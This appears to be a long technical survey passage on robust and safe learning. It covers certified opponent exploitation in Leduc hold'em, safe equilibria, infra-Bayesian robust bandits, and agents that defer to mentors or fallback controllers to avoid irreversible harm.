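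Li and Huang's guarantee limits the loss per hand, so the total loss can keep growing. In the guessing game, an opponent could pick heads until the player's intervals confirmed a bias, and then switch to tails. The opponent would lose nothing on average while picking heads, because the player would still be tossing a fair coin, and after the switch would win up to 0.1 per round until the player noticed. Over 10,000 rounds, a budget of 0.1 permits a total loss of up to 1,000. Cutting the budget to 0.006 would reduce that limit to 60, but the player would then earn only 0.003 per round from a correct model.

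### How much did certified play win?

Li and Huang ran their main experiment in Leduc hold'em, which has six cards and two betting rounds. They wrote 24 opponents. Half played an equilibrium strategy except for one or two blunders, and the other half deviated from it slightly at every decision. Each match lasted 800 hands, with 10 repetitions per opponent and a budget of 0.15 chips per hand.

They compared their method with several others. A binary gate tests a suspected weakness in 10% of hands and plays the equilibrium strategy in the rest. It switches to a full best response only when its winnings from those hands confirm a profit. A fixed mixture plays a best response to the conservative model in half of the hands and the equilibrium strategy in the rest. A fixed restricted response always uses p = 0.5. The table gives exact expected gains over equilibrium play, averaged over the last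 fifth of each match.

| Method | Gain, chips per hand | Opponents exploited, of 24 | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| Binary gate | 0.034 | 11 | Not certified |
| Fixed mixture | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Fixed restricted response | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |

The certified method earned about six times as much as the binary gate, which lost money against three opponents because it kept spending money on inconclusive probes. The fixed mixture earned slightly more but was nearly 14 times as exploitable as the budget allowed. A best response to a model close to equilibrium can be extremely exploitable. Playing it half the time keeps about half of that exploitability, whereas the restricted response hedges within each hand.

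The fixed restricted response did almost as well as the certified method and stayed within the budget, so most of the gain came from using a restricted response, not from adjusting p. But the fixed method doesn't guarantee that it will stay within the budget. In a smaller comparison, p = 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65%. The certified method earned only 18% of what a player who knew each opponent's strategy could have won.

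Li and Huang then tested the method against opponents who adapted to it. One computed a best response to the player's current strategy in every hand. It won at most 0.063 chips in any hand, exactly the certificate's limit, while a version of the player with no budget lost an average of 1.79 per hand. Another opponent pretended to be weak and then switched to a best response. Against it, the certified player lost 0.009 per hand and the unbudgeted one lost 1.25. Over 36,000 hands in three games, no expected loss exceeded its certificate by more than a small numerical tolerance. The theorem already guarantees this, so the test is mainly evidence that the program implements the method correctly.

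The second game was Liar's Dice, with one three-sided die per player and a budget of 0.05. The certified method gained 0.181 per hand and the binary gate gained 0.031, while the fixed mixture's exploitability was 4.4 times the budget. The third game was a version of Leduc with five card ranks instead of three, in which all 12 opponents deviated slightly at many decisions. The certified method gained only 0.008 and the gate 0.002, while the fixed mixture's exploitability was about ten times the budget.

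The player gained little in the larger game because it was slow to detect deviations. Even in ordinary Leduc, confirming that an action's frequency has risen from 10% to 28% takes about a thousand observations, and 800 hands provide only 40 to 155 observations per group of situations. With a detector better suited to long matches, the player confirmed deviations by none of the 12 opponents in five-rank Leduc after 800 hands, one after 2,400 and four after 5,000. By then it had gained an average of 0.007 chips per hand, while best responses to the true strategies would have gained 0.38.

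A player can also fail to detect large mistakes. In five-rank Leduc, three other opponents made blunders from which a best response would gain at least 1.3 chips per hand, but they made them only in a situation that rarely arose. The certified player won nothing extra from these opponents in 800 hands.

### What the certificate takes for granted

The certificate requires an accurate model of the game, though not of the opponent. If the opponent has a move that is missing from the game tree, such as reading the seed of the player's random number generator, they may be able to do more damage than the worst reply in the tree. The player also needs to know the game's value. Li and Huang estimate it with an equilibrium-finding program, and any error in the estimate adds to the possible loss.

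The search for the most damaging reply also has to be feasible. In these games it took 3 to 22 milliseconds, compared with 4 to 35 seconds to compute each restricted response. But Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) point out in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* that such a search conventionally visits the whole game tree. Two-player limit hold'em has about 10¹⁸ states, and Jeary and Turrini put the no-limit version at 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Li and Huang leave certificates for games of that size to future work. An approximate search could miss the worst reply, so it would need to provide a proven upper bound on the loss.

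### Games that are not zero-sum

In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy also secures the maximin value. In other games it may not, and *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) illustrates this with the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10.

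In one equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time and gets −0.1 on average. But a driver who does this against someone who always goes straight averages −1.9. A driver who always swerves is guaranteed at least −1, the maximin value, but can never win.

Ganzfried proposes a compromise called a safe equilibrium. In the simplest version, the player assumes that the opponent tries to hurt it with probability ε and otherwise pursues its own interests. In Chicken, the player can keep swerving 90% of the time if ε is at most 0.1, and should always swerve if ε is higher. Other games have strategies in between. In one of Ganzfried's examples, a defender protects three targets. By our calculation, the defender's worst-case payoff is about −3.1 with the equilibrium strategy and −0.96 with the maximin strategy. For ε between 0.314 and 0.569, a safe equilibrium uses a third strategy, with a worst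 case of about −1.8.

If the player has a model of the opponent, it can assume that the opponent follows the model with probability ε instead of trying to cause harm. This extends the restricted Nash response to games that are not zero-sum. But the player has to choose ε with no guarantee that it matches the opponent's behavior. Computing a safe equilibrium is also at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient general method is known.

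With more than two players, the maximin value may be very low, because it allows for all the others acting together against the player. Jeary and Turrini suggest using the worst-case payoff of the player's initial strategy as the floor in multiplayer games too. This floor can't be higher than the maximin value, so a player could meet it and still lose almost everything to a coalition.

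## Can hypotheses describe only part of the world?

An ordinary hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the learner might observe, so one wrong detail makes it false. A less ambitious hypothesis about the guessing game could be that the opponent picks heads with probability at least 0.6 in every round, whatever has happened before. This leaves open how the opponent decides, so it can be true even if the opponent's strategy is too complicated for the learner to describe.

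If the hypothesis is true, a learner that always guesses heads earns at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round on average. This holds even if the opponent knows the learner's program and does as much harm as the constraint allows. The empty hypothesis, which rules nothing out, is always true, but it guarantees only 0, which the learner can get by tossing a fair coin to choose each guess.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel built a theory of learning, called infra-Bayesianism, on this idea. AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, introduces it as a change to Bayesian decision theory for when the world is outside the learner's hypothesis class or can simulate what the learner will do.

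### Credal sets and worst cases

A partial hypothesis corresponds to a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. In the guessing game, "at least 0.6" allows every probability of heads from 0.6 to 1, and the empty hypothesis allows every probability from 0 to 1. The learner judges an action by its worst expected payoff over the set and picks the action with the best worst case:

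best action = the action a with the highest (min over P in the set of E_P[payoff of a])

Convexity means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. Requiring it doesn't change the worst-case expected payoff, because a mixture's expected payoff lies between those of the two distributions.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with an experiment about two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People usually value a $100 bet on red as much as one on black from the same urn, but value both bets less when the mixture is unknown. A Bayesian with payoffs linear in money can't value the bets this way, because the values of the two bets on the unknown urn must add up to $100. If the learner's credal set allows any probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet on the unknown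 urn is worth $40.

The adversary in this calculation may be a real opponent or just a way of expressing caution. It can choose anything in the set without penalty but nothing outside it, unlike the adversary in robust control that is penalized for each departure from a model.

### The robust bandit game

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees only the result of the arm it chose. Kosoy's thesis introduced a version with partial hypotheses, now called robust bandits. Each hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to every arm x. The game works as follows:

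1. Before the first round, the adversary picks a true hypothesis h* from the learner's class, without revealing it.
2. In each round, the learner chooses an arm x.
3. The adversary chooses any distribution in h*(x), using everything that has happened so far.
4. The learner sees an outcome y from that distribution and receives a reward r(x, y).

The benchmark is the best worst case of a player who knows h* but can't foresee the adversary's choices:

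V* = max over x of (min over P in h*(x) of E_P[r(x, y)])

regret after T rounds = T × V* − expected total reward

The adversary moves after seeing the arm. We can therefore model a private coin toss in the guessing game by treating each probability of guessing heads as an arm, so the adversary sees the probability but not the toss.

Exponential weights already has low regret by this standard in the guessing game. If heads always has probability at least 0.6, guessing heads every time would earn at least 2,000 on average over 10,000 rounds. Exponential weights falls at most 118 short of the better fixed guess, so it earns at least 1,882 on average, without using the hypothesis. More generally, Kosoy and Pathak note that EXP3 handles robust bandits with finitely many arms.

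The new theory matters when there are too many arms to try. Kosoy's example is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema is unpredictable and may depend on the lights. A hypothesis specifies the average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road, but not how the trips are split.

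There are infinitely many possible timings, and drivers might change their behaviour abruptly when a light passes some threshold. Methods that assume stable behaviour or a smooth response therefore don't apply. Kosoy proved that an algorithm can still keep regret to about √T, but didn't prove that it can run in a reasonable time.

### Learning what the adversary can do

Kosoy and Pathak solve a special case efficiently. Arms and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is a weighted sum of their coordinates, and a hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the expected outcome y must satisfy:

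Cy + Bx + d = 0

For example, an equation could fix the sum of two coordinates of y and let the adversary choose how to divide it between them. The learner doesn't know the coefficients C, B and d. A technical condition rules out equations whose solutions barely touch the edge of the outcome ball, because a small error in such equations could greatly change the worst case.

Kosoy and Pathak combine each arm and outcome into a single vector (1, x, y). The equations then mean that vectors with possible expected outcomes lie in a fixed flat space through the origin. The learner approximates this space with an ellipsoid, which it enlarges as it sees what the adversary can do. Their simpler learner works in blocks of n rounds:

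1. Start with a very small ellipsoid around the origin.
2. Before each block, list for each arm x the outcomes y for which (1, x, y) is inside the ellipsoid.
3. If some arm has no such outcomes, choose it. Otherwise, choose the arm whose worst listed outcome gives the highest reward.
4. Play that arm for the whole block and average the outcomes.
5. If the average outcome gives a vector outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid to include it.

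The learner plans for the worst outcome among those similar to what it has already seen, so it is optimistic about what the adversary can do. It doesn't need to know about options the adversary never uses.

When the adversary does something new, the learner may lose up to a constant times n in that block. But each surprise multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of surprises grows only like log n. In a block without a surprise, the average reward is at least the worst case the learner planned for. That is at most about 1/√n below V*, since averaging n noisy outcomes leaves errors of about this size. The total regret is therefore of order

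n log n + T/√n

Setting n = T^(2/3) makes this about T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms.

The constants in such rates can be large. With two-dimensional arms and outcomes and a million rounds, n is 10,000 and there are 100 blocks. The proof allows up to 153 surprises, which is more than the number of blocks, so it guarantees nothing after a million rounds. The learner may do much better than its bound, but Kosoy and Pathak report no experiments.

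### A faster learner and its limits

The simpler learner always finishes a block, even if the first few outcomes are clearly outside the ellipsoid. Kosoy and Pathak's second learner avoids this waste. It considers every outcome in the ball, but adds a penalty for outcomes unlike those it has seen:

score of arm x = min over y of [r(x, y) + √T × p(x, y)]

The function p(x, y) is 1 on the surface of the ellipsoid and larger outside it. The learner plays the arm with the highest score, updates the average outcome after every round, and ends the block once the number of rounds in the block times p(x, average outcome) reaches 1. Each block adds about √T to the regret, and there are about log T blocks. The remaining error is about 1/√T per round. Total regret is therefore about √T, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million rounds, that is roughly 1,000, compared with 10,000 for the simpler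 learner. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from the researchers' notes.

No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which √T is a known lower bound. Linear bandits are the special case where the outcome is the reward itself and its average is a linear function of the arm.

Both learners run in polynomial time, but small changes to the problem make it much harder.

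| Version of the problem | What Kosoy and Pathak show |
|---|---|
| Arms and outcomes in balls | Regret of about √T in polynomial time |
| Arms in a simplex, outcomes in a ball | EXP3 achieves about √T in polynomial time |
| Arms in a ball, outcomes in a simplex | NP-hard |
| Arms in a polytope such as a cube, outcomes in a ball | NP-hard |
| Arms and outcomes in balls, but C depends on the arm | NP-hard |

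An efficient learner for any of the NP-hard versions would give an efficient randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists consider impossible. The simplex result is especially inconvenient because a simplex is the natural way to represent probabilities over a finite list of outcomes.

The proof for the cube uses a network of points. Each corner of the cube assigns 1 or −1 to every point, which splits the points into two groups. Kosoy and Pathak construct a hypothesis under which a corner's worst-case reward rises with the number of links between its groups. Finding the best arm then means finding the split that cuts the most links, which is an NP-hard problem. It would be just as hard if the learner already knew the true hypothesis.

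In another construction, finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard. Each hypothesis corresponds to a group of k people, and the best arm is to name that group. The adversary shows the learner the same friendship network every round, and an arm earns the full reward only if all the people in the named group are friends with each other. To keep regret low, the learner has to find such a group itself, which is also NP-hard.

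### Tasks with several steps

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to episodic reinforcement learning. Each arm is a policy for a whole episode, and each outcome is everything that happens in that episode.

This can help with opponents who react to the learner. In the earlier game, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0, exponential weights earned only about 1 per round against an opponent who copied the learner's previous move. The learner could instead plan ten rounds at a time and include the hypothesis that the opponent copies the learner's previous move within each block. Even in the worst case, where the opponent defects in the first round, cooperating nine times and then defecting would earn 0 + 8 × 3 + 5 = 29, or 2.9 per round. If the hypothesis is true, a learner with low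 robust regret will eventually earn about that much.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm learns which constraints hold by imitating a prediction market. Each hypothesis corresponds to a bettor, who profits on average if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecast is outside the hypothesis's credal set. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. This means no bettor can keep profiting forever, so the forecasts must come to agree with every true hypothesis.

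The forecasts could still be too optimistic. If a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm whose true reward is 0.8, a market that always predicts 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits when rewards are lower than the market predicts.

The resulting regret for episodes with a finite number of states and actions is about H√(S³AT), where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. The previous best bound grew like T^(2/3). The new algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and whether an efficient one can also achieve regret that grows like √T is an open question.

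### Why updating needs an offset

The bandit learners estimate which constraints hold. A learner that plans ahead also has to update its credal sets as it observes events. Applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set, the obvious method, can make the learner abandon a good plan.

Suppose an urn contains one red ball and two others, each of which is black or yellow. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the learner wins 1. If it is not, the learner is told so and bets on red or black, winning 1 if the bet is correct. Before the draw, planning to bet on black guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning, because the plan wins if either of the two non-red balls is drawn. Planning to bet on red guarantees only a 1/3 chance, since both non-red balls might be black.

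When the learner hears that the ball isn't yellow, updating each distribution separately gives black a probability between 0 and 2/3 and red a probability between 1/3 and 1. Red now has the better worst case, so the learner switches to red, even though its original plan was better and nothing unexpected has happened.

| Bet if the ball isn't yellow | Worst case before the draw | After updating each distribution | After the infra-Bayesian update |
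|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Infra-Bayesianism avoids the switch by attaching a number b, called the offset, to each distribution μ. After an observation, the update is

(μ, b) → (μ restricted to the cases still possible, b + expected payoff in the cases ruled out)

and the value of an action is the lowest total of its expected payoff under the restricted μ plus the offset. If the urn has two black balls, black has probability 2/3 and the offset is 0. If it has two yellow balls, black has probability 0 and the offset is 2/3. The bet on black is therefore worth 2/3 in both cases. A final step rescales the values, which has no effect here because they already have the right scale.

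With only one distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every action's value, and the method reduces to Bayes' rule. With several, the learner has to remember what it would have earned in cases that didn't occur.

### The first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. The agent handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It stores a finite list of distributions with offsets and compares a fixed set of candidate policies.

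The agent can combine hypotheses by averaging their worst-case values using prior weights, as a Bayesian would, or by taking the lowest value across all of them. With one distribution and the same prior as a Bayesian agent, it made exactly the same choices as that agent in four two-armed bandits, as the theory predicts.

In the next test, the first arm gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change in any way within these ranges every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round. Its regret compared with the better arm is at most 0.3 per round, while always choosing the first arm could lead to a regret of 0.5. The Bayesian baselines were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some therefore chose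 the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm, so the comparison mostly shows the effect of a bad prior.

A third test added a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In the risky world, but not the safe one, the better arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The reported regrets imply that this chance was 1% per pull and that each run lasted 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worse of the two worlds, but used an ordinary prior over which arm was more likely to give the reward of 1. The Bayesian agents in the table chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

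| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The Bayesian with the wrong prior kept pulling the trapped arm because most pulls did no harm. Each pull had a 1% chance of catastrophe, so the chance of at least one in 100 pulls was 63%, close to the observed rate. Thompson sampling barely helped.

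In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically chose the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds. Avoiding the better arm kept it from gathering evidence that could have shown the arm was safe. Aryal and colleagues describe the wrong prior as severe misspecification, but the Bayesian agent's hypothesis class contained the true world in every run. The experiment therefore tests sensitivity to the prior rather than the problem infra-Bayesianism was designed to solve.

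Their last experiment used Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box, or take it together with an open box containing $1. A predictor has already put $10 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In the researchers' version, the predictor reads the agent's policy and has accuracy α. If the agent takes only the closed box with probability p, its expected reward is

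10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + 1 − p

The expected reward increases with p, the probability of taking only the closed box, when the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55, so the agent should take only that box. With a perfect predictor, an agent that does this gets 10, while one that takes both boxes gets 1. The infra-Bayesian agent chose the best policy at every accuracy. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, on the grounds that the choice can't change what is already in them.

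The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and faced no uncertainty that a worst-case rule could address. It succeeded because it evaluated whole policies, and any method that maximised the formula above would have done equally well.

### How much does a true constraint guarantee?

The robust benchmark can be far below what the learner could have earned. If the opponent picks heads 90% of the time and the only hypothesis is "at least 0.6", the benchmark is 0.2 per round, while always guessing heads would earn 0.8. Kosoy describes this weaker standard as a tradeoff for making weaker assumptions, and Kosoy and Pathak call it easier than competing with the best hypothesis in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy defend it for tasks with several steps, citing a theorem that regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the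 length of an episode.

A richer class raises the benchmark, because several partial hypotheses can be true at once and a learner with low regret on all of them gets nearly as much reward as the best of them guarantees. In this example, adding "at least 0.8" to the class would raise the benchmark to 0.6. In the test with changing probabilities, the infra-Bayesian agent had only one hypothesis, so it would have stayed with the second arm even if the first had given higher rewards for thousands of rounds.

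Low regret doesn't rule out foolish behaviour either. Suppose an opponent may fine the learner 10 in any round, and the learner can throw away 1 for no benefit. If the only hypothesis allows a fine every round, the benchmark is −10 per round, and a learner that threw away 1 whenever it escaped a fine would still meet that benchmark. Adding the hypothesis that fines have probability at most one half in each round would rule this out, because the learner must also do well if that hypothesis is true. But no manageable class covers every regularity the world might have, and larger classes generally take more data and computation to learn.

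The guarantee still requires at least one true hypothesis in the class. Designers can always ensure this by including the empty hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak's linear problem already includes it, since setting all the coefficients to zero leaves equations that every outcome satisfies. Their regret bound therefore provides a safety guarantee, although the guaranteed payoff may be too low to be useful.

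These guarantees all hold even against a strategic opponent who knows the learner's method, as long as a true constraint binds the opponent, because the definition of regret already allows for such an opponent. But the opponent may obey a constraint only until the learner relies on it. Suppose the opponent picks heads with probability 0.6 for 5,000 rounds against a learner that uses exponential weights with a learning rate of 0.0118. The learner wins about 940. If the opponent then picks tails every time, it wins this back in about 1,000 rounds, and it can toss fair coins for the rest of the game. "At least 0.6" was true for the first 5,000 rounds, but only the empty hypothesis is true of the whole game. Constraints that the opponent can't break, such as the rules of the game or a limited budget, don't have this weakness.

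## When should a learner hand over to a conservative policy?

A low average loss doesn't make a learner safe if one mistake can't be undone. Suppose a learner makes √n mistakes in n rounds, and each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a fatal accident. After 10,000 rounds, 1% of its choices have been mistakes, and the chance that it has survived is 37%. After a million rounds, only 0.1% of its choices have been mistakes, but the chance that it has survived is about 1 in 23,000.

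*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and the learner can't tell which is which. Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the learner can recover from any error. Some theorems instead compare the learner only with what another policy would earn from the learner's current position. A learner that has just entered Hell does perfectly by that standard, because every policy would earn the same from there.

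More thorough exploration makes the problem worse. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a proof that a learner guaranteed to become optimal in any environment must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

The learner therefore needs some knowledge that doesn't come from its own trial and error. One source is a fallback policy that someone already trusts. A handover scheme combines this policy with a trigger for taking control from the learner and a rule for giving it back.

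### Switching between controllers

The plainest example is the Simplex architecture from control engineering. An advanced controller, too complex to verify, normally runs the system. A decision module checks its commands and switches to a simpler, verified controller if they might lead to danger. *S3A* (2012) lists pacemakers, aircraft electronics and remote-controlled cars among the architecture's uses. In an aircraft system described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the fallback is a preset roll-and-pull manoeuvre that keeps the plane from hitting the ground.

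The right moment to switch depends on what the fallback can do. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback controller can keep the system safe from that state onward. Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second, and the fallback is to brake at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, and the advanced controller could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared between checks, the car might travel just over 2 metres before the next check and then need just over 41.2 metres to stop. The module must therefore hand over if the wall is less than 43.3 metres away.

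This guarantee holds even if the advanced controller is wrong about everything, but it requires a correct model of the brakes. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only half the expected rate, it will hit the wall at more than 13 metres per second. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that any safe switching rule is limited by how well engineers can describe the recoverable states.

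*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also describes switching back from the conservative controller once the system is safe and stable. The learner should have to meet a stricter condition to regain control than to keep it, or the two controllers may alternate rapidly at the boundary.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that engineers don't have to verify the fallback in advance if the system checks commands while it runs. In one of its case studies, groups of simulated F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

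The same idea works when the learner has only a set of plausible models. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the learner adds up the harm so far, the harm from the proposed action, and the most pessimistic forecast of later harm under a known safe policy. If these amounts are 4, 1 and 6 and the budget is 10, the safe policy takes over because the sum is 11. With high probability, total harm then stays within the budget, provided the set contains the true model.

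### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen study handovers in far more general environments. Like AIXI, their agent uses a mixture of all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. It normally takes the action with the highest predicted value, a discounted average of future rewards. One or more trusted mentors, who may be people or programs, serve as fallback policies.

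The agent's name comes from a change to the range of rewards it considers possible. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses also allow a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little left to gain and a great deal to lose. If it gives probability p to receiving −L forever, then

predicted value ≤ 1 − (L + 1) × p

With L = 999, a probability of just 0.2% brings the value down to −1, which is the threshold for a handover. In each step t, the agent follows these rules:

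1. If the highest predicted value is −1 or lower, let a mentor choose the action for this step.
2. With probability t^(−1/3), pick a mentor at random and let it act for the next ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor.
3. If neither rule applies, take the action with the highest predicted value.

Under the first rule, the agent regains control as soon as the predicted value recovers. Under the second rule, random periods let the agent learn about good strategies that it would never have tried. These periods become rarer but longer. The table shows our own calculation for γ = 0.99, excluding the safety handovers under the first rule.

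| Steps so far | Chance of starting a mentor period | Length of the period | Share of steps under a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 115 | 93% |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 | 4% |

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor in almost every step. At each step, they compare the agent's true value with the value of following a mentor from the same point. The sum of the squared shortfalls over T steps grows roughly like T^(2/3), so the sum of the shortfalls grows at most like T^(5/6). The constants are so large that with L = 999, γ = 0.99, one mentor and an environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the bound is not useful until about 10²⁵ steps.

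This comparison always starts from the agent's own position, so an agent that had already ruined itself would still count as matching its mentors. The regret bound therefore doesn't rule out irreversible harm, and ruling it out requires a separate safety result.

### Why the agent respects precedent

Let E be an event that the agent's action could complete, such as deleting the last backup of a database, and let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises it. The argument has four steps:

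1. For every environment in the mixture, there is a twisted copy that behaves identically until E first happens and then pays −L forever.
2. Observations made before E can't count against the copy, because it has made the same predictions as the original.
3. If E happens, the agent must therefore give a probability of at least about 2^(−K(E)) to receiving −L forever.
4. If L is large enough, the predicted value after E is −1 or lower. The agent acts for itself only when some action has a higher value than that, so it chooses a different action.

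There is a constant C such that if L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C), the agent never makes E happen before a mentor does. Nobody needs to write E down or know that it is harmful. But the protection weakens as E recurs. If L is 1,000 times the required size, the guarantee covers only the first 36 occurrences of E.

The agent also becomes more dependent on its mentors as L grows. If w is the prior weight of the true environment, then

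expected number of safety handovers ≤ L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

With the same numbers as before, the limit is about 7 million steps. Covering events for which K(E) + C is 100 would require an L of about 10³⁰, which would raise the limit to nearly 10³⁴ steps. The agent also treats good and bad novelties alike, so it may avoid a simple, unprecedented success that its mentors could never have achieved.

### Which guarantees need a grain of truth?

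Ebtekar and Cohen assume that the true environment has positive weight w in the mixture. The regret bound and the limit on safety handovers depend on this assumption because both contain ln(1/w), which goes to infinity as w goes to zero. The proof of the safety result doesn't use w and requires only the twisted copies, which exist whether or not any of the originals is true. The safety guarantee therefore holds even when the true environment is outside the hypothesis class, although the mentors might then have to act most of the time.

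Many strategic agents satisfy the assumption. An environment in the mixture can contain an opponent that remembers everything and reacts to every move, as long as a program can approximate its behaviour in the required way. But the countering opponent must be outside the class. Suppose it plays the guessing game against this agent, with rewards of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and one mentor always tosses a fair coin. The agent loses every round in which it acts for itself, while the mentor averages 0.5. If this opponent had positive weight, the regret bound would imply that the agent catches up with the mentor, which is impossible.

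Losing doesn't set off the trigger either, because the trigger responds to the prospect of −L and a loss yields 0. The theorems don't rule out the agent losing almost forever.

No program can compute this agent's choices, so no real opponent could either. But a practical version would have to be computable, and an opponent with slightly more computing power could run it. The safety argument might still hold for such a version, provided its hypothesis class contained a twisted copy of every hypothesis with enough weight.

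The safety guarantee also covers only the agent's own actions. An opponent can still cause the harm directly, or create a precedent by tricking a mentor into causing E once.

### An earlier pessimistic agent

The Golden Handcuffs agent is a simpler version of the agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). The earlier agent ranks its models of the world by probability, keeps the top ones until their combined probability reaches β, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. It defers to a mentor if the worst case has zero value under every policy, or if the mentor could do much better according to models drawn at random from the agent's beliefs.

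Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of deferring tends to zero, but they give no rates. Their safety result also uses twisted copies:

chance that the agent never causes E first ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true environment, and c is the weight of its twisted copy relative to w. If w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, the agent needs β = 0.9999999 for a 99% guarantee. If the true environment isn't in the class, the theorem guarantees nothing. This agent ignores improbable models, so a twisted copy protects it only while the copy remains among the top models. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which should raise the true environment's weight.

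One of Ebtekar and Cohen's examples also shows a weakness in deferring to a mentor. Choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. However close β is to 1, the agent eventually chooses heads noticeably more than half of the time. Let E be the event that an observer becomes 99% sure that the choices are biased. Under the mentor alone, E would probably never happen, but with the agent it is certain to happen eventually. When β is close to 1, the safety theorem makes it unlikely that the agent completes E itself. Instead, the agent's choices make the observer almost 99% sure, and then one of the mentor's ordinary coin tosses usually completes E. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge the general problem that a mentor inherits the results of everyone else's past actions.

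### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Another approach does not model the environment at all. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), a learner faces a new situation each round and can ask a mentor what to do. The payoff of an action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding it in every round. The learner never sees these payoffs. It assumes local generalisation, meaning that if the mentor's action is right in one situation, it is nearly as good in a similar one.

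This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose situations are points on a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in another. A learner that plays a million rounds and asks the mentor 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 90% of the sections. The mentor is never in danger, but the learner's chance of survival is about 1 in 75,000. The 2024 paper proves that the worst-case chance of survival tends to zero for any learner whose rate of asking tends to zero.

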